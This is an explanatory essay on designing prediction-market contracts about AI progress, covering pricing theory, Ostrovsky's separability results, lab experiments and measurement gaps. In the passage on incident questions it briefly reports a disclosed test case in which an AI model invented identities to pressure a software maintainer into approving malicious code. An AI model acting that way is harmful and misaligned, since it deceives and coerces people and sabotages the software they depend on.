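# Designing Prediction Market Questions About AI Progress

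## What a prediction market is and who holds the knowledge about AI

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts whose value depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price lies between $0 and $1. People commonly read that price as a probability, so 55 cents means a chance of roughly 55%. The modern form goes back to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people have traded contracts on American elections since 1988. Today traders can also buy contracts on wars, interest rates, sports results and artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month.

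AI is a difficult subject for a prediction market because much of the best evidence about how fast it is improving is held by people at a few companies and the small number of outsiders those companies give access to. That evidence can affect the market price only if one of these people trades, or if someone who has learned from them does.

### Contracts, orders and prices

A prediction market might sell a contract for 55 cents that pays $1 if a certain laboratory releases its next model before March. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects an average profit of 15 cents per contract, from a 70% chance of gaining 45 cents and a 30% chance of losing 55 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% can instead buy the matching "no" contract, which costs 45 cents and pays $1 if the laboratory does not release the model in time.

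On the large exchanges, traders buy and sell through an order book, a list of standing offers. Some traders ("makers") post offers and wait, while others ("takers") accept them. Say the book holds offers to sell 100 contracts at 55 cents, 200 at 57 and 300 at 60. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely buys all the contracts at 55 and 57 cents, 300 in total, for $169. The cheapest remaining offer is now 60 cents, so her purchase has raised the price by five cents. Anyone watching can see the rise without knowing who she is or why she bought. In principle she should keep buying until the offers reach 70 cents, because she expects to profit on every contract below that price. The core of the case for prediction markets in a primer on the blog Astral Codex Ten is that whoever spots a wrong price makes money by correcting it.

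Kalshi and Polymarket dominate real-money trading on prediction markets. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Both exchanges handle billions of dollars a month, but very little of that concerns AI. According to a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% of Polymarket's. There are dozens of AI markets with about $25 million in volume, according to the same essay.

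Manifold uses play money, and its users can write their own questions, which they cannot do on the two big exchanges. Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Its users submit probabilities, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Some of its tournaments pay prizes, including one on the automation of work with a $35,000 pool. On an exchange, someone with private information can push the price further by buying more when she is sure of it, but on Metaculus she submits one forecast like everybody else.

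### Hayek's argument

Economists usually trace the case for trusting such prices to Hayek's argument about planned economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy runs on, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. He was thinking less of scientific knowledge than of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer will sail half empty or a manager's knowledge of an idle machine. Much of this knowledge never gets into statistics.

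He argues that prices let people act on one another's knowledge without exchanging it. In his example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails. The few people who know about it buy more or sell less, the price rises, and thousands of users who have never heard of the cause start to use less of it.

Manufacturers need tin, however, so they trade it whether or not they have a view about its future. People buy a contract that pays out when an AI model passes a test only to profit from a belief or to insure themselves against an outcome, and someone has to take the other side. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues for AI contracts in Hayek's terms, but concedes that neither motive has yet brought in enough traders for contracts on AI's effects on jobs.

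### How far a price is a probability

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that researchers who cited Hayek had never shown formally why a contract's price should equal a probability. He worked out what the price would be if traders cared only about expected profit, staked their whole budgets, and had budgets unrelated to their beliefs. At a price *p*, each dollar on the "yes" side buys 1/*p* contracts and each dollar on the "no" side buys 1/(1 − *p*). Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the price settles where the share of traders on the "yes" side is *p*. At 55 cents, 55% of traders put the chance above 55%, but their average belief could lie anywhere between about 30% and 80%.

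Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that sensible traders do not stake all their money. In their basic model, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q* buys *w*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts at price *p*. With $1,000, the trader who believes the probability is 70% would buy 606 contracts at 55 cents and spend a third of her money. Purchases must equal sales across the market, which makes *p* equal the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other assumptions about traders' caution, the price differs from that average, but usually by no more than a percentage point when beliefs span about ten points. The gap grows when beliefs differ more widely and when prices are close to $0 or $1.

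For everyday use that seems to me a good enough answer to Manski.

A price that averages traders' beliefs doesn't necessarily pool their knowledge, which is the purpose that matters most with AI. Suppose the general public holds 99% of the money in a market and puts the chance of some event at 40%, while one engineer with the remaining 1% has seen the results and is 95% sure. The weighted average is 40.55%, so the engineer's knowledge has moved the price by about half a cent. The price stays there unless other traders notice the purchase, wonder what the buyer knows and revise their own beliefs. Manski notes that the theorems in which a price captures all private information assume that traders start from shared beliefs and learn from the market in this way. Even then, the result holds only for certain payoffs, which theorists call separable.

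Prices can also differ from beliefs when people trade for insurance, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume nobody does. For example, the founders of a start-up that a rival's launch would ruin might sensibly pay 60 cents for a contract they think is worth 55. Limits on capital can also keep traders from correcting prices. The election site PredictIt let nobody bet more than $850, but Astral Codex Ten's author, who thought its prices leaned slightly conservative, estimated that correcting them would take about $85,000.

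Low-priced contracts on Kalshi also tend to be overpriced. Across 300,000 contracts, Bürgi and colleagues found that those costing less than 10 cents won far less often than buyers needed to break even, so a price of 6 cents on some dramatic AI event probably overstates its chance. They also found that prices grow more accurate as a market nears its close. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, looked at 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices matched actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from them near the end. Both results can hold, since a price may move towards the right answer and still be systematically off. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the match between prices and outcomes differs by subject, so a good record on sports gives little assurance about AI.

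### Who knows what about AI

Staff at AI laboratories know the most, because they see the scores of unreleased models and how training runs are going, and some of them know the launch date. Outside evaluators see part of this. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model.

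People outside the AI laboratories have narrower knowledge. People who create a benchmark know its questions, including any they keep secret, and which answers in its answer key are wrong. Those errors can limit the score any model will reach. Chip makers and data-centre builders know who has ordered how much hardware and for when. Their knowledge helps predict how much computing power a company will have a year later, but relates only loosely to what its models will be able to do with it.

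The clearest public evidence of how much stays private is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers.

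A gap between insiders and the public had existed since at least August, when Anthropic published a risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If there had been a contract that August on whether METR would put the speed-up at about two, someone with the private version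 would have had good reason to pay more for it than someone with the public one.

Outsiders did guess lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) Mowshowitz grants that one could argue from released models alone that the pace had barely changed, but he says the unreleased ones rule that out. He was not surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been saying loudly that their private information pointed this way, and he thinks others should have listened. If he is right, insiders had already shared what they knew, but listeners lacked a reason to believe them. Traders who stake money give others a reason to believe them, which is a good argument for having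 a market here.

Even the redacted pages do not contain a definite answer. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, staff put the gain in their personal work at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Hayek's picture of scattered knowledge fits this case well but fits a launch date poorly, because one person may know the date.

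### From private knowledge to a price

Who has useful knowledge depends on the contract's question. Capability questions are about what AI systems can do, such as whether any model will exceed a stated score on a named test by a given date. Laboratory staff, evaluators and the people who wrote the test all know something about that. Timeline questions are about when something will happen. Insiders may already know the date of a product launch next month, but nobody knows the date of an event some years off, such as the automation of AI research.

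Incident questions ask whether AI will be involved in some harm or near miss, and the first to know may be the company, a victim or a tester. Bot Mutiny reports a case disclosed by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A contract on "a serious AI incident" might or might not pay out on this case, depending on its wording.

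For private knowledge of any kind to reach a price, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone knows something relevant. For the automation of research in the 2030s, perhaps no one does, and the price can then be no better than informed opinion.
2. That person may and can trade. Confidentiality agreements, company rules and the law stand in the way of many laboratory staff and evaluators.
3. Trading pays. The trader who bought 300 contracts for $169 expects to make $41 if she is right about the 70%. That would hardly repay a week's research, let alone the risk of losing a job.
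4. The payoff depends on what they know. Someone who has seen an unreleased model do remarkable things gains little from a contract on which released model tops a public ranking this Friday.
5. Others can read the information from the price. A rise from 40 to 45 cents might come from an engineer, from a company buying insurance or from an enthusiast with money to spare.

There is some encouraging evidence on the last of these. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to measure how far prices move in response to informed trading, and found a larger effect in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones. Many AI contracts depend on the decisions of a single company, so they resemble single-name markets. But the measure is an average over many trades, so someone who sees one contract jump five cents still has to guess who bought it.

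## Which payoffs can combine private information

When traders start with the same beliefs and learn from each other's purchases, the price can reach the level it would have if they had shared all their information. Whether it does depends on what the contract pays in each circumstance. With some contracts, two insiders whose combined information reveals the outcome with certainty can each think 50 cents is the right price.

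### Two insiders and four states

Economists model private information with a list of *states of the world*, each of which specifies everything relevant to the contract. Suppose Ana works at laboratory A and Ben at laboratory B, and each knows only whether their own laboratory will release a new model by June. There are four states, in which both release, only A releases, only B releases, or neither does. Ana knows whether the true state is in {both, only A} or {only B, neither}, but she can't distinguish between the states within each group. Ben's groups are {both, only B} and {only A, neither}. If they shared what they knew, they would always know the exact state.

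They also have a *common prior*, meaning that before either heard about their laboratory's plans, they would have agreed on the probability of each of the four states. Say each laboratory has a one-half chance of releasing, whatever the other does, so each state has a probability of one quarter.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) models traders like Ana and Ben taking turns. The simpler of its two models uses a *market scoring rule*, invented by the economist Robin Hanson. A program posts an opening price, Ana replaces it with her own, Ben replaces Ana's, and they alternate for as many rounds as they like. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives a payment, which can be negative, for each price change they made. Under the quadratic version of the rule, a trader who moved the price from *y* to *z*, on a contract that turns out to pay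 *x*, receives (*x* − *y*)² − (*x* − *z*)². This is positive if the new price was closer to *x* than the old one and negative if it was further away. A trader thinking only about the current turn therefore maximizes her expected payment by setting the price to the payoff she expects.

This is equivalent to trading with an automated dealer whose price rises as people buy. Ostrovsky's other model is closer to a stock market, with competing market makers and people who buy and sell at random. His main result holds in both models.

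### A price that sticks at 50 cents

A contract that pays $1 if exactly one of the two laboratories releases a model by June opens at 50 cents, because it pays in two of the four equally likely states. If Ana knows that A will release, the contract pays only if B does not, which has a chance of one half, so she values it at 50 cents. If she knows that A will not release, it pays only if B does, so she still values it at 50 cents. The same is true for Ben, who knows only whether B will release. Neither has a reason to move the price, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction. The price stays at 50 cents, even though Ana and Ben could work out the payoff by sharing what they know.

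The failure depends on the even odds. Suppose each laboratory has a 60% chance of releasing, so the contract opens at 48 cents. Ana values it at 40 cents if A will release, since that is the chance that B will not, and at 60 cents if A will not release. Her trade therefore reveals her laboratory's plans. Ben then knows both laboratories' plans and moves the price to $0 or $1.

Exact deadlocks may be too rare to matter. Ostrovsky notes that in his scoring-rule model, the market combines traders' private information under almost any prior, at least if the traders do not randomise their moves. Whether this also holds when they randomise is an open question.

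Near-deadlocks are a more practical worry, because the trader who reveals the first clue earns so little. With 60% odds and the quadratic rule, Ana earns about 1 cent on average by trading first and Ben earns 24 cents by trading second, so each would much rather go second. With 51% odds, Ana can move the price by only about a cent in either direction and expects to make a hundredth of a cent. On a real exchange, the trading fee alone would deter her from trading.

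A different payoff fixes this without any change in what Ana and Ben know. Suppose the contract pays $1 if *at least one* laboratory releases a model, and each laboratory again has even odds of releasing. The price opens at 75 cents. Now suppose neither laboratory will release. Ana knows that A will not, so she moves the price to 50 cents. Ben infers that A will not release, because Ana would otherwise have moved the price to $1. He knows that B will not release either, so he moves the price to zero. Under the quadratic rule, Ana earns 31 cents and Ben earns 25. The program that posted the opening price loses the 56 cents they gain.

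Listing one contract per laboratory also works. Ana moves A's contract to $0 or $1, Ben does the same with B's, and anyone can tell from the two prices whether exactly one laboratory will release. A single contract that pays 50 cents for each release works too. Its price settles at $0 if neither laboratory will release, 50 cents if exactly one will, and $1 if both will. On the original contract, a price of 50 cents was uninformative.

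| Contract | Both release | Only A | Only B | Neither | Can Ana and Ben get stuck at a wrong price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one releases | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0 | Yes, for example at 50 cents with even odds |
| At least one releases | $1 | $1 | $1 | $0 | No |
| Both release | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| A releases | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 | No, Ana settles it alone |
| 50 cents per release | $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | No |

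### Separable contracts and Ostrovsky's theorem

The theory depends on whether a false consensus is possible. Let *X*(ω) be the contract's payoff in state ω. Given who knows what, the contract is *non-separable* if there is some prior and some price *v* such that, in every state the prior allows, every trader expects a payoff of exactly *v*, but *X*(ω) differs from *v* in at least one of those states. Otherwise, the contract is *separable*.

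The definition covers every prior, so "exactly one releases" counts as non-separable even when the odds are 60%. This is strict, but the contract writer doesn't know what traders believe. Beliefs also shift during trading, so traders can start from harmless odds and reach a deadlock later.

"At least one releases" passes. Whenever a laboratory releases, its insider knows this and values the contract at $1. If a release is possible, $1 is therefore the only price everybody could agree on. Ana must then value the contract at $1 even when she knows that A will not release, which means she is certain that B will. The probability that neither releases is therefore zero, and the consensus is correct.

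Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges to the contract's true value as trading approaches its close, for every prior and in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. If the contract is non-separable, then for some prior and some equilibrium the price does not converge to the true value.

The second half is easy to prove. If everyone starts from the prior that allows a false consensus and repeats the price *v* forever, everyone expects a payoff of *v*, so nobody can expect to profit by doing anything else.

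For the first half, imagine an outsider who knows only the prior and how traders behave, and who watches every price. After each trade she updates her probabilities for the states. She can't expect her next update to raise or lower a probability on average, because if she did, she would have changed it already. Her probabilities therefore form what is called a martingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that bounded martingales converge.

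Suppose the outsider's probabilities settle on a mixture of states in which the contract pays different amounts. Separability means that, whatever the price, there is some chance that at least one trader expects a different payoff. He could profit by correcting the price, and since beliefs have stopped changing, he could make about as much at any later turn. In equilibrium he would not pass up that profit forever, so the outsider must end up certain of what the contract pays. If the price still differed from that payoff, even she could profit by correcting it, and so could any of the traders.

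This argument holds even when traders bluff and wait, as Ana and Ben have reasons to do. If one trader knows the outcome, every contract is separable, however awkwardly it is worded. For example, a cloud provider's manager who has booked launch capacity for both laboratories could work out the answer to "exactly one releases" alone.

Ostrovsky does not prove that his main models always have an equilibrium, though he does for a version in which traders choose from a limited range of trade sizes. The theorem also guarantees convergence only as trading approaches its close, so the price may not be good a month beforehand. According to *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012), simpler traders, who set the price to their own expectation at every turn, pool all their information within a finite number of rounds if the contract is separable.

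### A points test for yes-or-no contracts

Ostrovsky gives an equivalent condition that is much easier to use than checking every possible prior, which is hopeless by hand. For a contract that pays either $1 or nothing, each trader is assigned some points, positive or negative, for each thing he or she might know. The contract is separable exactly when the points can be chosen so that the traders' total is above zero in every state that pays and below zero in every state that does not.

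For "at least one releases", each insider can get 3 points for a release and −1 for no release. The totals are 6 if both release, 2 if one does and −2 if neither does, so the contract passes. "Exactly one releases" cannot pass. Ana's points for a release plus Ben's for no release would have to be positive, and so would Ana's for no release plus Ben's for a release, so the sum of all four numbers would have to be positive. But the totals for "both" and "neither" would have to be negative, and they add up to the same sum, so it would also have to be negative.

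Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a weighted threshold function. Joan Feigenbaum and her co-authors had already shown that these are the payoffs guaranteed to combine traders' private information in an earlier market model, in which traders always report their expectations honestly. Ostrovsky showed that the result also holds when traders behave strategically.

Trading can combine private information on many natural questions about AI. One example is whether at least three of five laboratories will release a model by June, if each laboratory has an insider who trades. The same is true of any contract that pays when a sum of separately known quantities exceeds some level. Products of positive quantities work too, because their logarithms add up. For example, a contract might pay if the effective computing power behind a laboratory's next model exceeds a stated figure, where effective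 computing power is the number of chips times the length of the training run times the efficiency of the algorithms. If a supplier knows the number of chips, an operations manager knows the length of the run and a researcher knows the efficiency, trading can combine what they know.

A useful test is whether a piece of news always moves the contract's value in the same direction. More chips can only raise the value of a contract on high computing power, whatever the researcher knows. A release by A raises the value of "exactly one releases" if B does not release and lowers it if B does, so Ana cannot express what she knows by buying or selling.

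A constant direction is necessary but not quite enough. Consider a contract that pays if *some* laboratory releases a model that passes a certain test by June. Engineers at A and B each know whether their own model passes, and a manager at each laboratory knows whether it will launch in time. Passing and launching are both good news whatever the others know. Now suppose four states are equally likely:

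- A's model passes and A launches, while B's model fails and B does not launch (pays $1).
- B's model passes and B launches, while A's model fails and A does not launch (pays $1).
- Both models pass and neither laboratory launches (pays nothing).
- Both laboratories launch and neither model passes (pays nothing).

Whatever they know, each of the four people is left with two possible states, one in which the contract pays and one in which it does not. All four therefore value it at 50 cents, and the price stays there. These odds are contrived, but a realistic contract such as "any company releases a model that scores above 80%" has the same structure.

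Separate contracts for A and B would solve the problem. A's contract opens at 25 cents. If A's model passes, the engineer moves the price to 50 cents, and the manager then moves it to $0 or $1. The original contract would also work if one person at each laboratory knew both facts. Whether a question can combine private information depends on how that information is divided within companies, which outsiders usually have to guess.

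### How many contracts it takes

Since splitting a question helps, the next step is to find the smallest set of contracts that is enough. Chen and colleagues require that the prices converge to what pooled knowledge implies, and that an observer can work out from them the probability of the event she cares about. A contract that pays $1 in every state meets only the first requirement, because its price is always correct but gives no information about the event.

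An organiser who doesn't know who knows what may need many contracts. One contract for every state is always enough, and that many are necessary if the organiser wants the probability of every event. Even for a single event, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of contracts must be at least one less than the number of states in which the event happens or the number in which it doesn't, whichever is smaller. If ten separate yes-or-no facts matter, there are 1,024 states, and an event that happens in half of them needs at least 511 contracts.

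If the organiser does know who knows what, one contract can be enough, because its payoff can give each piece of knowledge its own digit. For Ana and Ben, a contract could pay 1 cent if A releases and 10 cents if B releases. The price ends at 0, 1, 10 or 11 cents, each corresponding to one state. Chen and colleagues concede that traders would find such a contract strange. They also considered a compromise, choosing the fewest contracts from a list of natural ones, and proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always solves it for long lists.

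They conclude that existing markets probably fail to draw out everything their traders know, and that better design would draw out more. A sensible rule of thumb is one contract per group of people who share a secret. For releases, that means one contract per laboratory. The same applies to "some laboratory releases a model that passes", with perhaps a second contract on the test score alone if engineers and managers do not talk to each other.

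### When traders can look for more information

So far Ana and Ben have traded only on what they already knew, but a deadlock might tempt one of them to find out more. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) adds this possibility to Ostrovsky's model by letting each trader pay for a noisy signal about the state before setting a price.

In one example, a contract pays $0, $1, $2 or $3, depending on which of four states is true. Two traders know different things, but both value the contract at $1.50, so the price stays there even though the true payoff is $0. One trader then buys a signal that makes the true state look somewhat more likely, and moves the price to $1.20. The other infers that only one of the states he considers possible would have led to that price and moves it to $0, profiting without buying a signal. So when one trader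 buys a little information, the price can come to reflect everything the other knows.

In the same example, suppose a poll asks everybody for one forecast without showing them the others'. The poll's average improves gradually as information becomes cheaper. The market is no better than the poll until the cost of information falls below a certain level. Then one trader starts to buy signals, the other can read the result from the price, and the market's accuracy jumps to 100%.

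Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that if a contract pays a different amount in every state, its price always combines traders' private information once information is cheap enough, regardless of who knows what. A yes-or-no contract has only two payoffs, so it can't meet this condition when there are more than two states. If a contract pays the same amount in two states and either less in two others or more in two others, its price can stay wrong however cheap information becomes, as long as it isn't free. The standard example is "Exactly one releases."

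To see why, suppose "only A" and "only B" each have a probability of 49%, and "both" and "neither" 1% each. Odds like these might arise if each laboratory tends to hold back when the other goes ahead. Ana values the contract at 98 cents whether or not A will release, and so does Ben whether or not B will. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who learned the outcome at a price of *p* would expect to gain *p*(1 − *p*), before subtracting the cost of the information. That is about 2 cents here, and 0.2 cents if the price is 99.8 cents. Whatever the information costs, the expected gain is smaller than that cost once the price is close enough to $1. If both laboratories then release, the price will have been close to $1 for a contract that pays nothing, even though Ana and Ben each held half of the evidence.

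Apart from contracts that pay the same in every state, only two kinds escape these problems regardless of who knows what and without anyone buying information. The first pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, like "at least one releases". The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and the same middle amount everywhere else, like the contract that pays 50 cents per release when there are two laboratories. Galanis and Mikhalishchev call both kinds uninformative because they single out only one or two states from what may be a very long list.

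### Why anyone would trade with an insider

A deeper difficulty is the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey described in 1982. Suppose traders share a prior and have no motive to trade apart from their private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone involved is willing to make a particular trade, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on, then none of them can expect to gain from the trade.

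One trader's gain is the other's loss, so their gains add up to zero in every state. If both expected to profit, then averaging each trader's gain over the states in which they trade, using their shared prior, would give two positive numbers that add up to zero, which is impossible.

Suppose the public odds that A releases by June are even, and Ana offers to sell Ben a contract for 45 cents that pays $1 if it does. Going by the public odds alone, Ben would expect a profit of 5 cents. But Ana knows whether A will release by then, and she would sell at 45 cents only if it won't. Ben should refuse this offer and any other she has a reason to make. Asking what the other side knows lets people learn from prices, but taken far enough, it stops them from trading at all.

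Somebody therefore has to be willing to lose money. In one of Ostrovsky's two models it is a dealer who expects to lose up to a fixed amount, and in the other it is people who trade at random. On a real exchange, the losers can be people who bet for fun, companies that want insurance and people who overrate their own judgement. A sponsor who wants the information can also choose to cover a dealer's losses. Ana and Ben collected 56 cents for moving the price from 75 cents to zero, and that was the cost of learning what they knew.

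### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters can check the theory because they decide what each trader knows. The classic test is Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983, final version 1988). They ran eleven markets, each with eight or twelve students from the University of Chicago, Caltech or the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. In every period the hidden state was X, Y or Z. If it was X, half the students got the clue "not Y" and the other half got "not Z". No student knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

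In one series of markets, students traded a single certificate that paid different people different amounts. In one of these markets, it paid some students 300 francs (the experiment's currency) in state Z and others only 60. Prices in this series did not reflect the students' combined clues. In a second series, students traded three contracts, one for each state, and in a third they traded a single certificate that paid everyone the same. Plott and Sunder reported that prices in both of these series came close to the value implied by the combined clues.

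They suspected that it mattered whether traders could tell what motivated other people's actions. If a certificate pays some people more than others, a high bid may come from someone with a good clue or from someone who would be paid more. Contracts on AI can have the same problem even though they pay everyone the same $1, because that dollar is worth more to someone buying insurance than to a speculator.

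Suppose a certificate pays every holder 50, 240 or 490 francs with equal probability, and the true value is 50. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) spell out the reasoning the students need. Students with the clue "not 240" value the certificate at 270, and those with "not 490" value it at 145. Anyone with "not 50" would value it at 365, and so would buy at prices between 270 and 365. Since nobody does, nobody can have that clue, and the value must be 50.

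This certificate is separable. A student who knows that the value isn't 50 will never accept a price below 240, so everyone can agree on such a price only if nobody has that clue, which happens only when the value is 50. The same argument, applied to students who know that the value isn't 490, rules out a wrong consensus above 240. Theory therefore predicts that the market will combine the students' information.

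Corgnet and colleagues tested that prediction again in a preregistered study, using 144 students in 20 sessions to repeat the two series that had worked. This gave them four times as much data as the original. The result did not hold up. In one of the original markets, the contract on state X was worth 230 francs when X was the true state, and its average price in three such periods was 170, 215 and 215. In the replication, the averages for those periods were 88, 107 and 98. Over all sessions, a model in which students used only their own clues and learned nothing from prices came closer to the actual prices than the model with full pooling.

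In the later version of the study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) combined the two features that Plott and Sunder had tested separately. Students traded one contract for each state, and each contract paid every holder the same amount. This time they found robust evidence that traders pooled their private information. Many prediction markets work this way. A set of contracts on which company will have the top-ranked model, one for each company, fits this design, but a lone contract on a single outcome does not.

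Other experiments have had some success with imprecise clues, which are closer to what an insider usually has, but Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) caution that the result can depend on the setting.

*How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) analysed many experimental markets in which the researchers knew what information each trader had been given. On average, prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. To apply this roughly to a prediction market, suppose public evidence puts the chance of a release at 50%, and adding everything insiders know would raise it to 90%. We should then expect a price below 70 cents. If the price rises to 65 cents without any public news, insiders' combined information may well imply a higher probability.

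### Traders who are unsure of the odds

The traders in Ostrovsky's model know the odds they start from. Most people thinking about advanced AI do not, and many prefer to avoid bets whose odds they cannot pin down, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A trader who thinks the chance is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and who judges every bet by its worst case, will buy only below 30 cents and sell only above 60. Another trader with different evidence might have a range of 50% to 80%. Neither will trade at 55 cents, so the price can stay there indefinitely even though each has evidence that would change the other's mind.

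Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, prove that with traders of this kind even a separable contract can fail to pool information, and they observed such failures in laboratory prediction markets. They then define a stricter class, *strongly separable* contracts, for which pooling works, and their laboratory results supported this too. But no contract is strongly separable for every way information might be divided among traders. Even "at least one releases", which passed every earlier test however information was divided, is no longer guaranteed to pool it when traders are unsure enough of the odds. This seems a bigger problem for a contract on the 2030s than for one on next month's launches, where traders can start from past release schedules.

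### Rankings of laboratories

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, have models in a public ranking, and an insider at each one knows the score that their own model will get. A contract that pays if A comes first passes the points test. A's insider adds 10 to the power of A's score to the total, and the insiders at B and C each subtract 10 to the power of theirs. If A leads by at least one point, its number is at least ten times either rival's, so the total is positive. If A trails either rival, the total is negative.

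A market on "A comes second" can fail to combine private information. Suppose everyone already knows A's score, and B and C are each equally likely to be above or below it. A is second if exactly one of them is above, so the insiders at B and C are in the same position as Ana and Ben, and the price stays at 50 cents. A market on "A finishes in the top two" does not have this problem. An organiser who wants the probability of second place can list "first" and "top two" and subtract the price of "first" from the price of "top two".

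Contracts on gaps between competitors behave similarly. "The best Chinese model will be within ten points of the best American one" can fail to combine traders' private information, because a high Chinese score makes yes more likely if the American score is high and less likely if it is low. "The best Chinese model will be no more than ten points behind" avoids this problem, since a higher Chinese score never makes yes less likely. It is also probably what most people asking want to know.

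A question about the middle of a range can combine private information when the contracts on either side of it are trading too. If "neither releases", "exactly one releases" and "both release" are all trading, Ana and Ben can move the prices of "neither" and "both", and the price of "exactly one" must be one dollar minus those two prices.

### "AGI by 2030"

A contract that pays if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2030 has several of these difficulties at once. AGI usually means a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds, but definitions differ. Suppose a panel will decide whether the contract pays, and it could take AGI to mean either the ability to do most office jobs or the ability to learn a new skill as quickly as a person. An engineer knows which one of these her laboratory's system will achieve, and that it won't achieve the other. A panel member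 knows which definition the panel will use. If both definitions and both kinds of system are equally likely, the engineer and the panel member each value the contract at 50 cents, even though together they know whether it will pay.

Chen and colleagues' presidential election example has the same structure. One trader knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and the other knows only whether the Iowa result will match the national one. Both value the contract on the presidency at 50 cents. Adding a contract on Iowa solves the problem, because the first trader moves its price and the second can then work out who will be president. For AGI, the counterpart would be one contract on office jobs and another on learning new skills. The engineer could move both without guessing what the panel thinks.

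A definition that requires one system to pass every test on a list works better than a loose one, because an "all of these" condition passes the points test if different people know the results of different tests. With several laboratories in the race, though, the condition becomes "some laboratory's system passes all of them", which can get stuck in the same way as the contract on passing and launching. Using one contract per laboratory helps here too, but it spreads the available money more thinly.

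Splitting the question cannot help when people disagree for reasons other than private information. Two researchers may have read the same papers and seen the same unreleased models, yet one puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% and the other at 70%, because they began with different views of how hard the remaining problems are. The theorems assume a common prior, so they do not apply in this case. A price of 40 cents on such a contract may be just an average of opinions weighted by money.

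## Tying a contract to a measurement of AI

A contract's price gives the probability of the event described in its rules, which may not be the event people care about. Someone may want to know whether AI can do research mathematics, but an exchange has no way to settle a bet on that, so it lists a contract on something it can check, such as whether a mathematics institute will announce a prize by a certain date. The rules also name a resolution source, the page or organisation used to determine the outcome. The measurement gap is the difference between the event in the rules and the fact one wants to learn. In contracts on AI, this gap can keep the price from reflecting most of what insiders know.

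### What the gap does to a price

Two things can go wrong. The capability may exist without the contract paying, because nobody runs the test in time, the model stays unreleased or the wording leaves it out. The contract may also pay without the capability, because a company trained on the test questions or the threshold was too low. Together they give the price:

P(yes) = P(capability) × P(yes if present) + P(no capability) × P(yes if absent)

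Suppose the contract pays $1 in 40% of the cases where the capability exists and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't. If traders put the chance of the capability at 30%, the contract is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 cents. If new information raises their estimate to 60%, it is worth 26 cents. The price moves by the change in their estimate times the difference between the two payout rates, here 35 points.

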